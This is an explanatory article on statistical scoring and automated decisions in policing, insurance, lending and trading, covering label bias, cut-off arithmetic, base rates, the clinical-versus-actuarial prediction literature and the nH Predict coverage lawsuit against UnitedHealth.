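# Automated decision-making in policing, insurance and banking: statistical scores, human judgement and responsibility

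## How a statistical score becomes a decision

Automated decision-making is the use of a computer model to make a decision about a person, place or transaction, or to help staff make one. Police forces use these models to choose where to patrol and whom to look at more closely. Insurers use them to set premiums and pick out suspicious claims. Lenders use them to approve or refuse credit, and trading firms use them to buy and sell. The model usually produces a score, a number that ranks cases or estimates the chance of an outcome, such as a missed loan payment. The institution then sets a threshold, the score at which its action changes, for example from approval to refusal.

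Artificial intelligence, which includes such models, is now common in British finance. In the survey reported in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 75% of the 118 firms that responded already used it in some form. In the next survey, in October 2026, 86% of 196 firms did, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) says the two figures should be compared with care, since the mix of firms and the questions changed, and the results describe only the firms that took part.

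### From old records to a new case

A lender that wants to predict which applicants will repay can use its files on thousands of past customers. Each file contains the inputs, which are facts the lender knew on the day of the application (income, existing debts, earlier missed payments), and the outcome, or target variable, which is what happened afterwards. A model is a formula that links the two. In logistic regression, an old and still common method, the formula multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum z into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^−z). Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the outcomes in the old files most likely. Gradient boosting replaces the weighted sum with a long series of small decision trees, each of which corrects some of the error left by the earlier trees. It made up 32% of the uses that firms reported to the Bank of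 England in 2024, more than any other type of model.

When a new applicant arrives, the lender knows the applicant's inputs but not yet the outcome. The formula turns the inputs into a score, and a rule turns the score into an action. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, writes the simplest rule as D = 1 if ŷ > τ and D = 0 otherwise, where ŷ is the prediction, τ the threshold and D the decision. The prediction is usually imperfect. The records may contain errors or carry the bias of the people who made the earlier decisions, and the developers may have left out something important.

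Adding inputs to a model generally improves its predictions of the recorded outcome, but *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) shows why it can still be a mistake. Suppose that police patrol one district heavily and another hardly at all, while the residents of both offend equally often. If developers add the home address to a model of arrests, it will predict arrests better but offending worse, because the address carries information about the patrols. The paper calls this kind of gap between the recorded outcome and the one that matters "label bias". Researchers can rarely measure it, because they rarely have the true outcome to compare with.

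### The outcome is a value judgement

No file records creditworthiness directly, so somebody has to choose a recorded event to represent it. The usual choice is a missed payment, according to *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023), but *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023) points out that the definition of default is itself a choice. Many lenders use 90 days past due. *A procedure for loss-optimising default definitions across simulated credit risk scenarios* (Botha, Beyers and de Villiers, 2019) found little objective evidence that this convention suits lenders in general. The study simulated loan portfolios and looked for the definition that would lose the lender the least money, since one that applies too early includes customers who would have caught up and one that applies too late identifies defaults after the money has gone. It found a best definition only for some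 kinds of portfolio.

Police data are harder to interpret because an arrest is partly a record of what the police did. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) distinguishes predicting an arrest from predicting a conviction, and predicting any offence from predicting a violent one. It cites Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach on COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The tool uses arrests as a proxy for crimes, so it does not account for false arrests or crimes that led to no arrest. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) concludes that such models predict who may be arrested rather than who may commit a crime. If police also use the forecasts to direct patrols, the resulting arrests enter the data and create a feedback loop.

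*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial score that American health systems and insurers use to select patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The score was meant to identify the patients with the greatest need. The developers had insurance claims, so they used cost as a proxy for need and built the model to predict the next year's medical costs, leaving race out of the inputs. Among 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one hospital, those with the same score went on to have similar costs, with Black patients costing $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995 at the median score. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, averaging 4.8 chronic conditions compared with 3.8 at the threshold for automatic selection. Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs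 a year than White patients with the same number of conditions, which the researchers attribute to barriers to access and to the way the health system deals with Black patients.

The researchers then trained new models on the same hospital's data to predict different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The cost model's top group accounted for 16.5% of all spending, against 12.1% for the conditions model, but only 10.5% of all active chronic conditions, against 14.8%. To choose between the models, someone must first decide how far the programme is meant to save money and how far it is meant to treat the sick. Obermeyer and colleagues call predicting cost a reasonable choice, given that saving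 money was part of the programme's aim.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that these findings concern one algorithm at one academic medical centre. The caution applies more to the size of the gap than to its cause, because the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms of this type and measured their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

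It is less clear whether routine testing would have caught the problem. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional check would have accepted cost as reliable and well measured. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* says that a standard kind of check, comparing cost with other measures of illness, exposed the bias. These claims can both be true, because sicker patients do cost more on average. A test on all patients together therefore looks reassuring, and the bias appears only when the tester makes the comparison separately for each group.

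### Where the threshold comes from

A lender can derive its threshold from its accounts. Let m be the profit on a loan that the customer repays, L the loss on a default and p the probability of default. The expected profit on the loan is

(1 − p)m − pL

and this is positive as long as p < m/(m + L). With m = 200 and L = 1,800 the cut-off is 200/2,000, or 10%. At exactly that risk the lender expects to gain 0.9 × 200 = 180 and to lose 0.1 × 1,800 = 180. One default cancels the profit on nine good loans, so the lender turns down an applicant with a 12% risk, who would repay 88 times in 100. *Forecasting Probability of Default for Consumer Loan Management with Gaussian Mixture Models* (2020) states this sort of rule the other way round, as a minimum probability of repayment, which here would be 90%.

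In practice, cut-offs vary by product. *Credit acceptance process strategy case studies* (2014) sets them at 8.19% for instalment loans and 27.24% for cash loans in one scenario, and at 7.95% and 19.13% in another. In one of its tables, the instalment cut-off excluded 39% of applications. The risk was 27% among rejected applications and 3.9% among accepted ones, and accepting every application would have made the loss about seventeen times as large.

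In the simple formula, money that is not lent to a refused applicant lies idle. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) uses a more realistic calculation, in which the lender lends that money to another customer of average risk. If the average risk is 5%, the expected profit on the replacement loan is 0.95 × 200 − 0.05 × 1,800 = 100. Turning away a good customer then costs 100 instead of 200, and the cut-off falls to 100/1,900, or about 5.3%. A bank with money to spare would therefore lend to an applicant with a 7% risk, while a bank without it would refuse. The cut-off also depends on the price of the loan. *Bounds for rating override rates* (2012) starts from the requirement that the interest on a loan should at least cover the expected loss, and a lender that raises its profit on a repaid loan to 400 can accept risks up to 18%.

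The threshold depends on the lender's circumstances as well as the applicant's, and the formula does not include the loss to the person refused.

### Rare outcomes and false alarms

Much of policing and fraud detection deals with outcomes far rarer than loan default. Suppose that 1% of a group of 100,000 people will commit an offence. This 1% is the base rate, the frequency of the outcome in the whole group. A tool flags 80% of the future offenders and 5% of everybody else.

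| | Will offend | Will not offend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 4,950 | 5,750 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 94,050 | 94,250 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Recall is the share of real cases that the tool flags, here 800 out of 1,000, or 80%. The 4,950 people in the top row who will not offend are false positives, and the false positive rate is 4,950 out of 99,000, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged people who will offend, here 800 out of 5,750, or about 14%. About six out of seven flags are wrong, even though the tool catches most offenders and flags few of the people who will not offend, because there are 99 times as many people who will not offend as people who will. With a base rate of 10%, the same tool would have a precision of 64%, and with one offender in a thousand, its precision would fall below 2%. A police force therefore cannot work out from a vendor's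 claim of "80% detection" how many of its stops will be justified.

Overall accuracy is no better a guide, because the tool classifies 94.85% of people correctly, while one that never flagged anyone would be right about 99%. In the 2024 survey, 88% of firms that used AI told the Bank of England they monitored measures such as accuracy, precision and recall.

A score is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. If the tool gives each flagged person a risk of 14% and everyone else 0.2%, it is calibrated, because 14% of the first group and 0.2% of the second go on to offend. If it gives the flagged group a risk of 80%, it is badly miscalibrated, even though it flags the same people. Lenders need calibration because their cut-off is a probability. If applicants with a stated risk of 10% in fact default 15% of the time, the lender in the earlier example loses an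 average of 100 on each such loan. But even a perfectly calibrated score can predict the wrong outcome, as the hospital's did by predicting cost.

A precision of 14% is still fourteen times the base rate, so the flag is informative. Whether it justifies action depends on the action. Treating all 5,750 flagged people as suspects is worthwhile only if preventing one offence outweighs the harm of about six wrongful interventions, and that assumes every intervention on a real offender succeeds. Preventing one burglary may justify six unnecessary letters, but surely not six unnecessary arrests. The force could raise the threshold to get fewer false alarms, but it would miss more offenders. The lender faces the same trade-off, but the force has no accounts from which to calculate the harm of a wrongful search.

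### How much the model decides

Organisations can use the same score with a lot of staff involvement or none. The table lists typical arrangements, from least to most automated.

| | Advice | Default that staff may change | Automatic action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policing | A map of predicted crime informs a commander's patrol plan | Software assigns patrol areas and a sergeant may reassign them | A number-plate camera alerts patrols to a listed car |
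| Insurance | A claims handler sees a fraud score beside the file | An underwriter may adjust the premium that the model proposes | A website quotes a price and sells the policy |
| Lending | A loan officer reads the score with the application | The system recommends refusal and the officer may override it | An online lender approves or refuses at once |
| Trading | A signal appears on a trader's screen | The program sends an order unless the trader cancels it | The program sends orders by itself |

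The first two columns show forms of partial automation, in which a person may confirm or change the model's output. Staff may seldom use that power, either because they lack time or because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have led to a different judgement.

A single institution often combines several degrees of automation. In the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically marked for a care management programme. The hospital referred other patients who scored above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

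In 2024, firms told the Bank of England that 55% of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making and 2% were fully autonomous. The 2026 survey asked about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. DIGIT reports that, of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire, 80% used agents to support decisions, 46% let them act within predefined rules, 22% required human approval for certain actions and 2% gave them broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected to have agents executing trades, initiating payments or approving customer outcomes within a year. A fixed rule that refuses every applicant above 10% can operate without an agent, so these low figures do not mean that people make all the other decisions.

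Policing, insurance, lending and trading differ in who suffers from a mistake, whether anyone notices it and how much time there is to stop it. In policing, a person wrongly flagged can be searched or arrested, and a missed offender leaves a victim. Mistakes in insurance and lending hurt customers who pay too much or go without, and the firm itself when it underestimates a risk. A faulty trading program hurts its owner first, but it may set off other programs and harm other investors. The trading firm will probably see its loss the same day. A lender sees which of the people it accepted default, but never learns which of the others would have repaid. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* calls this bandit feedback, meaning that the institution observes outcomes only under the decision it took. Similarly, insurers don't see what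 claims would have come from customers driven away by a high quote, and police don't see offences that nobody reports. A police commander can study a patrol plan for hours, and a borrower can contest an instant refusal the following week, but a trading program may send thousands of orders before anyone has looked at the screen.

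## Whether statistical scores judge better than people

The case for letting a formula decide, in place of a police officer, an underwriter or a loan officer, runs as follows.

1. These decisions depend on predictions of what people will do.
2. Given the same information, a formula predicts at least as well as an expert.
3. A formula is also more consistent than an expert, and cheaper.
4. Therefore the formula should decide.

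Psychologists have tested the claim about accuracy since the 1920s, mostly on patients, students and prisoners. Direct tests on borrowers are much more recent.

### The comparisons from psychology and medicine

In 1928 the Illinois parole board published a study of 3,000 released prisoners by the sociologist Ernest Burgess. For each prisoner he took 21 facts, such as age, type of crime and number of previous offences, and counted those that experts considered favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left a sizeable share of cases undecided, according to Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. In a 1943 study, college counsellors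 predicted new students' grades after reading a thick file on each student and interviewing them. An equation that used only an aptitude test and the students' school grades predicted women's grades about as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better.

The psychologist Paul Meehl collected about 20 studies comparing experts with statistical formulas in his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He counted one as a win for the experts, but that study contained a statistical error and should have counted as a tie. In all the others, the formula did as well as the experts or better. By the time Dawes, Faust and Meehl reviewed the field in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), there were nearly 100 studies, and the results showed the same pattern.

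The largest review, Grove, Zald and colleagues' *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), is a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of 136 studies of health and behaviour. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate than the experts. Depending on the method of analysis, the formula was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and the expert in 6% to 16%. Grove and Meehl, reporting an early version of the results, counted 64 studies in which the formula did better, 64 ties and 8 in which the expert did better. They counted a result as a tie if the gap was smaller than roughly that between 50% and 60% of predictions correct. The evidence therefore supports the cautiously worded second premise, that formulas predict at least as well as experts, more strongly than the claim that they usually outperform them.

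The experts had an advantage in the comparison, because most of the studies gave them more information than the formula and none gave them less. Experience and professional training made little difference. The researchers had hoped to find areas where experts excel, but the eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common, and Grove and Meehl attribute them to chance and to the experts' extra information.

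Later reviews found similar results. Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) examined predictions about mental health and found that statistical methods were 13% more accurate than human judgement in the most rigorous group of studies. In hiring, Kuncel and colleagues (2013) compared ways of combining the same information about applicants. The correlation with later job performance was 0.44 for formulas and 0.28 for people's overall judgements, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

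However, a statistical score can predict better than experts and still predict poorly. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, describe parole decisions in Pennsylvania, where the interviewers' ratings had a correlation of only 0.06 with what happened after release. A formula based on the type of offence, past convictions and breaches of prison rules did clearly better, with a correlation of 0.22, but it still accounted for only about 5% of the variation in outcomes (0.22 squared). A parole board could accept this research and still doubt that a score of this quality should keep anyone in prison.

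### Consistency and cost

The formula does better partly because it is consistent. Kuncel and colleagues note that people are good at collecting information but worse at combining it into a decision. People give the same fact more weight in one case than in another, and their judgement varies with mood and fatigue. According to a working paper co-written by the economist Sendhil Mullainathan, different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and one judge may treat similar cases differently from day to day.

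This variation makes predictions less accurate. Suppose that an underwriter's considered view of applicants has a correlation of 0.5 with repayment, but that each judgement also contains random error with half the variance of that view. The correlation falls to 0.5 × √(1/1.5), or about 0.41. A formula that copied the underwriter's usual weights would restore the correlation to 0.5 without any extra information. Dawes, Faust and Meehl describe studies in which a statistical model of an expert's own judgements predicted better than the expert.

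But a formula also repeats its mistakes consistently. If a lender's formula overestimates the risk of lending to seasonal workers, it does so for every seasonal worker at every branch, whereas one loan officer in ten might have understood their income.

Grove and Meehl argue that when a formula and people predict equally well, the formula should be preferred because it is generally cheaper to use. This is plausible for a lender with 100,000 similar applications a year. It is less plausible for an insurer of unusual risks, such as film sets or racehorses, because the insurer would have to build and check a model for a few hundred policies.

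### How far the older results carry over

The studies in the meta-analysis covered parole violations, violence and company bankruptcies, so they are somewhat relevant to policing and lending. Modern institutions also have far more data than the psychologists had, which should favour the formula.

The older findings may not fully apply to insurance and banking. A patient has little reason to adjust his symptoms to suit a formula, but a fraudster who learns that an insurer checks claims above £5,000 can claim £4,900 instead. A trading rule may stop working once other firms follow it. Experts in the older studies usually worked without a formula, whereas today's underwriter often already has a score, so the practical question is often whether he improves on it.

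To compare a psychiatrist with a formula fairly, a researcher needs to know what happened to all the patients. The most serious difference in lending and criminal justice is that the decision itself often prevents anyone from finding out all the outcomes.

### The applicants who never got a loan

Suppose that 1,000 people apply for a loan and the loan officers accept 700, of whom 35 default. The lender wants to know whether a new model would have done better. The model would also have accepted 700 people, but it would have replaced 100 of those the officers chose with 100 they refused. Of the 100 borrowers the model would have dropped, 15 defaulted. The model is better if fewer than 15 of their replacements would have defaulted, but nobody knows how many would have, because they never got a loan.

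Researchers call this gap in the records the selective-labels problem. One remedy is to estimate how refused applicants would have behaved from the behaviour of accepted applicants with the same income, debts and payment history. This assumes that the two groups would have behaved alike, but the officers may have refused people for reasons that aren't in the file, such as an explanation of a missing payslip that made no sense. If so, the refused applicants were riskier than the accepted applicants they were matched with, and the estimate makes the model look better than it is.

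A lender can find out directly whether the applicants it would normally refuse would repay by lending to a random selection of them, but this costs money. With the earlier figures of a profit of 200 on each repaid loan and a loss of 1,800 on each default, lending to 100 people with a 25% risk of default would lose an expected 30,000. A court can hardly run a similar experiment, because it would have to release dangerous defendants.

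### The New York bail decisions

Kleinberg and colleagues found a partial way around the problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), which the US Bureau of Justice Assistance has summarised for general readers under the same title. After an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial in jail or at home. The researchers had records of 554,689 defendants in New York City from 2008 to 2013, of whom judges released about 74%. They trained a gradient-boosting model to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court, the risk that New York law told judges to consider.

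Their method uses the fact that some judges are more lenient than others, while cases are assigned largely by chance. Imagine that lenient and strict judges each hear 1,000 similar cases. The lenient judges release 850 defendants, of whom 130 miss their court date. The strict judges release 750, of whom 105 miss it. The researchers then use the model to pick out the 100 riskiest of the 850 defendants released by the lenient judges. If 45 of those 100 missed court, the other 750 account for 85 missed dates, 20 fewer than among the same number released by the strict judges. The researchers know all the outcomes for this group because all 850 defendants were actually released.

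The equal size of the two groups, 750 each, matters because a judge who releases more people accepts more risk and will usually have more failures, even if she is excellent at judging risk.

The judges misjudged some of the riskiest defendants. They released 48.5% of those whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear in court. In a simulation, following the model's ranking reduced "crime" (which in the study mainly means failure to appear) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced the number jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

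These larger figures depend on a stronger assumption than the comparison of lenient and strict judges does. That comparison can show only what would happen if the model jailed some of the people whom lenient judges released. To simulate releasing people whom judges jailed, the researchers had to estimate how those people would have behaved, using similar defendants who went free. The researchers also assumed that judges would follow the model's ranking, but no court tried this in the study. The result concerns courts with a steady flow of comparable cases assigned almost at random. Police officers choose whom to stop and where to look, so researchers can seldom find two officers who faced the same people.

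### Loans decided by machines and by people

*Rise of the Machines*, by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, compares loans from an experiment in which an American car-loan company randomly assigned 140,000 applications to human underwriters or an algorithm. Profit per loan was 10.2% higher for the algorithm, whose loans had higher interest rates and a 6.8% lower incidence of default. Random assignment deals with much of the selective-labels problem, because the underwriters and the algorithm chose from similar pools of applicants and were each judged on the loans they made. But higher profit per loan does not necessarily mean higher total profit, which also depends on how many loans each made.

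According to the version published in *Management Science*, people and the algorithm did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. As loans became riskier and more complex, people did much worse, while the algorithm's results stayed fairly stable. This pattern runs against a common division of labour, in which the computer handles routine cases and experienced staff take the difficult ones.

The gap was also wider near the lender's cut-offs, where an underwriter's interests were most likely to conflict with the lender's. An underwriter who is paid by volume, for example, has a reason to get a doubtful application past the cut-off. In her discussion of the paper, the economist Sasha Indarte (2021) asked how much of the advantage comes from better incentives and how much from better processing of information. A lender could fix bad incentives by changing how it pays its staff. She also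 asked whether the result would hold for other lenders and other kinds of loan.

A second experiment tested whether human judgement can improve on a model's score alone. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, worked with a company that supplies machine-generated credit scores to firms that sell to other businesses on credit. The firms used these scores to help make monthly credit decisions. The researchers gave a randomly chosen half of the firms a software slider that let users adjust the score according to their own judgement. Firms with the slider departed further from the model's recommended credit limit. Sutherland (2021) notes in *Technology is changing lending* that these departures were followed by larger falls in late payment and by larger orders.

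The slider and car-loan experiments had seemingly opposite results, but they made different comparisons. The car lender compared an algorithm with people who decided in its place. In the slider experiment, both groups had a model, but one could adjust it more easily. A firm that supplies the same customer every month may also know things about him that a car lender doesn't know about a stranger. And the slider may have helped partly by making its users think harder about each case, rather than only by letting them apply their private knowledge.

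More recent studies also find some value in human involvement. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment at a large European savings bank, which gave customers investment advice either from AI alone or from AI with a human banker who had the final say. The banker did not make the advice worse, and customers were more likely to follow it, especially on riskier investments, so the benefit was in persuasion rather than prediction. In another field experiment, described in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to question the AI's recommendations. How much staff add to a score evidently depends partly on how they respond to it.

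### The broken leg

Meehl himself raised the best-known objection to relying on formulas. Suppose a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, and we then learn that he has just broken his leg. Anyone would drop the formula's prediction, even though the formula has no term for broken legs and the statistician may have no data on them. In lending, the equivalent might be an applicant with a perfect payment record whose employer closed this morning.

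The objection is sound, and no formula can include every rare fact. But a new fact justifies an override only when it makes the formula more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose a formula gets 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions right, and in ten of the cases it gets wrong, a member of staff knows a rare fact that shows the error. If she overrides the formula only in those ten cases, the total rises to 910. If she also overrides it on a hunch in 50 other cases, 45 of which the formula had right, she corrects five errors and introduces 45. That net loss of 40 is four times what she gained from the genuine exceptions, and it brings the total down to 870.

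Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded from the research that experts who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions. A sensible institution would therefore permit overrides only for decisive facts that somebody can check, such as the closure of an applicant's employer or a mistaken identity, and record how the overrides turn out. An officer's feeling that an applicant seems unreliable would not justify an override, because it is neither decisive nor checkable.

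### What the local lender knows

Private information is a harder case than the broken-leg case because it is common. A loan officer who has visited a shop for ten years may know that the owner's son is about to take over or that a large customer is leaving. Economists call this soft information, meaning knowledge that is hard to put into a standard form.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, whose loan officers decide after seeing an AI recommendation. The officers added more profit beyond the recommendation when they used more soft information, and less when their interests diverged from the lender's. Their written comments show what they knew, and a discussant's slides list business prospects, family support, referrals, and explanations of lawsuits or cash-flow problems. According to the researchers' slides,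 the company relied on people alone from 2016 to 2020 and on AI alone from 2021 to mid-2023, then combined the two. A simple comparison of the three periods would be unreliable because the pandemic and the economy also affected whether small firms repaid.

In his Chicago dissertation on small-business lending, Liu separated the recorded facts from the information that loan officers gathered themselves. A machine-learning model used the recorded facts much better than the officers did, because they attended to only a few facts and overreacted to the most striking. But striking facts also prompted the officers to ask further questions, which gave them information the model did not have.

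Defenders of formulas can accept all this and still argue that the officer should not decide. The officer could rate the family's support from one to five, and the lender could enter the rating in the formula. Grove and Meehl describe a 1941 study that took a similar approach. People observed psychiatric patients, and a formula combined 30 ratings of them, some highly subjective. The resulting scale correctly predicted the outcome of electroshock therapy for about 81% of the 343 patients, while the psychiatric staff's own forecasts were right for about 45%.

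This is a good reply when the officer's knowledge falls into recurring categories, but less so when it is peculiar to one business. An officer who earns a bonus on each approved loan and learns that a rating of five secures approval also has an incentive to manipulate the rating. The conflict of interest that weakened the human underwriters could then affect the formula through its inputs.

### Accurate predictions of the wrong thing

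All these studies measure accuracy by agreement with a recorded outcome, which may be the wrong one to predict, as it was for the hospital score that predicted costs. A doctor who could see how ill a patient was might have chosen better than that score, even if the doctor predicted costs less accurately.

The same problem arises with the bail study. A judge may care more about a violent crime than a missed appointment, or hesitate to jail a defendant who would lose her job. If so, some of the judges' apparent errors were differences in aims. Kleinberg and colleagues tested this by examining other outcomes. They found that a release rule based on the model could reduce every category of crime they measured, including violent crime, while reducing racial disparities in jailing. This answers the objection only for the outcomes they measured, which did not include whether defendants lost their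 jobs.

Defenders of formulas can point out that people also pursue the wrong outcomes, often without saying so. A formula has a stated target, and a lender that finds its definition of default too strict can change it for every applicant at once. With 500 loan officers, it would have to change the habits of each one. But changing the target helps only if there is a record of the right outcome. Police have no complete record of offending, so comparing how well an officer and a formula predict arrests cannot show which is better at identifying offenders.

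The argument's first premise is also incomplete, because even a perfectly accurate forecast that a defendant will miss his court date does not determine whether the judge should jail him or arrange a reminder call the day before.

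## When a person in the process still decides

Institutions often have an employee review a score before they act on it, and describe the result as a human decision. Whether it is one depends on what the employee can do. A loan officer who sees only a 12% risk and a 10% cut-off can only repeat the comparison the computer has already made. To decide for herself, she needs information beyond the score, such as the applicant's bank statements, and enough time to read it. She also needs the competence to judge what she reads and the authority to override the score. If she is penalised whenever she overrides it, for example by losing part of her bonus, she will soon stop doing so.

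The rate at which staff agree with a model is not enough to establish whether they are still making the decisions. Suppose a model is right in 97 cases out of 100. A careful reviewer who catches every mistake agrees with it 97% of the time, while one who approves everything without opening a file agrees 100% of the time. The two rates look similar in a monthly report because the reviewers differ only in the three cases where the model is wrong.

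Two lawsuits against American health insurers depend on this difference. In both, patients claim that a doctor's role in refusing them coverage was a formality, and the insurers deny it. Neither case has gone to trial.

### nH Predict and the nursing-home stay

Medicare is the American public health insurance for older people, and under Medicare Advantage private companies provide it. Patients who leave hospital after a fall or a stroke may need several weeks in a nursing facility. The insurer reviews the stay while the patient is still there, and if it ends the cover, the patient must pay the bill or leave.

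UnitedHealth gives this work to naviHealth, a company it bought in 2020, which uses a tool called nH Predict. According to the plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with the records of six million earlier patients, and projects a length of stay and a discharge date. If the projection is based on how long similar patients stayed, it has the same weakness as any model trained on past decisions. Some of those patients may have left because their cover ran out rather than because they had recovered.

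UnitedHealth Group describes nH Predict as an aid to planning. Its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes a division of labour between about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and therapists, and about 122 medical directors, who are physicians. Coordinators may approve a stay but may not refuse one. A coordinator who cannot establish that the care is necessary passes the case to a medical director, who examines the patient's clinical information and applies the Medicare criteria. The company maintains that medical directors do not rely on nH Predict when they do this. New medical directors train for eight to twelve weeks.

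On this account, the physicians have the information, competence and authority that a real decision requires. The memorandum gives no figure for how long they spend on a case. According to the memorandum, coordinators do use nH Predict to help set the dates on which they review a patient's stay, although they make the final choice. This role is modest but can affect the outcome. A patient reviewed on day 14 can lose cover that day, while one reviewed on day 20 has six more days to recover. Even a physician who judges each file independently may never see the cases scheduled for later review.

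The plaintiffs' most serious allegation is that naviHealth set a target of keeping stays within 1% of the days the tool projected, and disciplined and dismissed employees who deviated. The allegation draws on reporting by the medical news outlet STAT, whose entry for the Online Journalism Awards describes an "overall target" and pressure on staff to follow the projections almost exactly. For a single patient with a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. If the target applied to the average of all stays, a coordinator could let one patient stay five days longer than projected, but only if others left a total of five days early. Either way, the target would give her a reason to refer a patient to a physician when the projected date arrived, whatever she thought of the patient's condition. No court has found that the target existed or that it changed anybody's decision.

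Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports that a spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth division that owns naviHealth, denied that naviHealth is used to make adverse coverage decisions. But according to a sample report attached to the original complaint and quoted by Medical Xpress (2023), the patient's health plan had received the report "for consideration in authorizing care". This wording suggests that someone at the plan was meant to consider the projection, but it does not show that the projection prevailed over a physician's view.

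### Where the "90% error rate" comes from

The 90% error rate that press reports and social media posts often attribute to nH Predict is the plaintiffs' estimate of the share of denials reversed on appeal. Nobody has measured the tool's error rate, and the plaintiffs offer their estimate "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party believes but cannot yet prove. They combine it with a second figure, that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal.

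If both figures are right and the insurer issues 10,000 denials, 20 patients appeal and 18 win. The other 9,980 denials remain untested. Most of these could be correct, since patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, but many could be wrong if the patients were too ill to appeal. The reversals alone are compatible with almost any error rate from 0.2% upwards. Even a successful appeal does not always mean that the first reviewer made a mistake, since the patient may have supplied a document that the reviewer lacked.

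The 0.2% also doesn't describe Medicare Advantage, because the complaint takes it from a study of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces. Better figures come from a report by the inspector general of the US health department, HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). According to a summary by PALTmed (2026), an association for professionals in long-term care, 19 companies refused 12% of requests for admission to a nursing facility in June 2024. Patients and their carers appealed against 18% of the refusals, and the companies reversed 95% of those, or about 17% of all refusals. That is the minimum share that would have been reversed if every refusal had been appealed, and it is high enough to justify the inspector general's concern.

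The reversal rate for requests that naviHealth handled was 97%, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the insurers. This rate is weak evidence about nH Predict, because it is barely above the industry's and concerns only admissions. UnitedHealth says its coordinators stopped using the tool for admissions in May 2023, a year before the period that the inspector studied. To measure the tool's errors, independent physicians would have to examine a random sample of patients, including those who never appealed, and compare the days each patient needed with the days the tool projected.

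### What the court has and has not decided

In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the plaintiffs' seven claims because federal Medicare law displaces state law on how insurers decide claims for coverage. He allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth had promised in its policy documents that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" would make the decisions, and a court can ask whether the company kept that promise without ruling on whether any patient deserved more care. At this stage the judge had to take the plaintiffs' allegations as true, so he made no finding about how UnitedHealth used the tool.

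The judge also excused the plaintiffs from completing Medicare's four levels of appeal before suing. They had alleged that the company issued a new denial after each successful appeal, and paid the few claims that neared the end of the appeals process to keep them out of court. If that is true, a patient's right to a human reviewer gives little protection, because the company can use a new automated projection to reverse the reviewer's decision within days.

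The parties then disputed which documents UnitedHealth had to produce. The company wanted to begin with only the question of whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' cases, but the court refused. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of 9 March, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins told UnitedHealth to produce records of how the tool works, what savings the company expected from buying naviHealth, whether the developers designed the tool to replace physicians, and how the company evaluated and paid the staff who used it. UnitedHealth must also name the members of its internal AI review board. It may withhold the source code, the data and the medical guidelines behind the tool. The judge wrote that whether nH Predict in fact decides coverage is a question for later.

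These are sensible priorities. The source code would show how the tool calculates 17 days, but the pay and disciplinary records could show whether a coordinator was free to allow 21.

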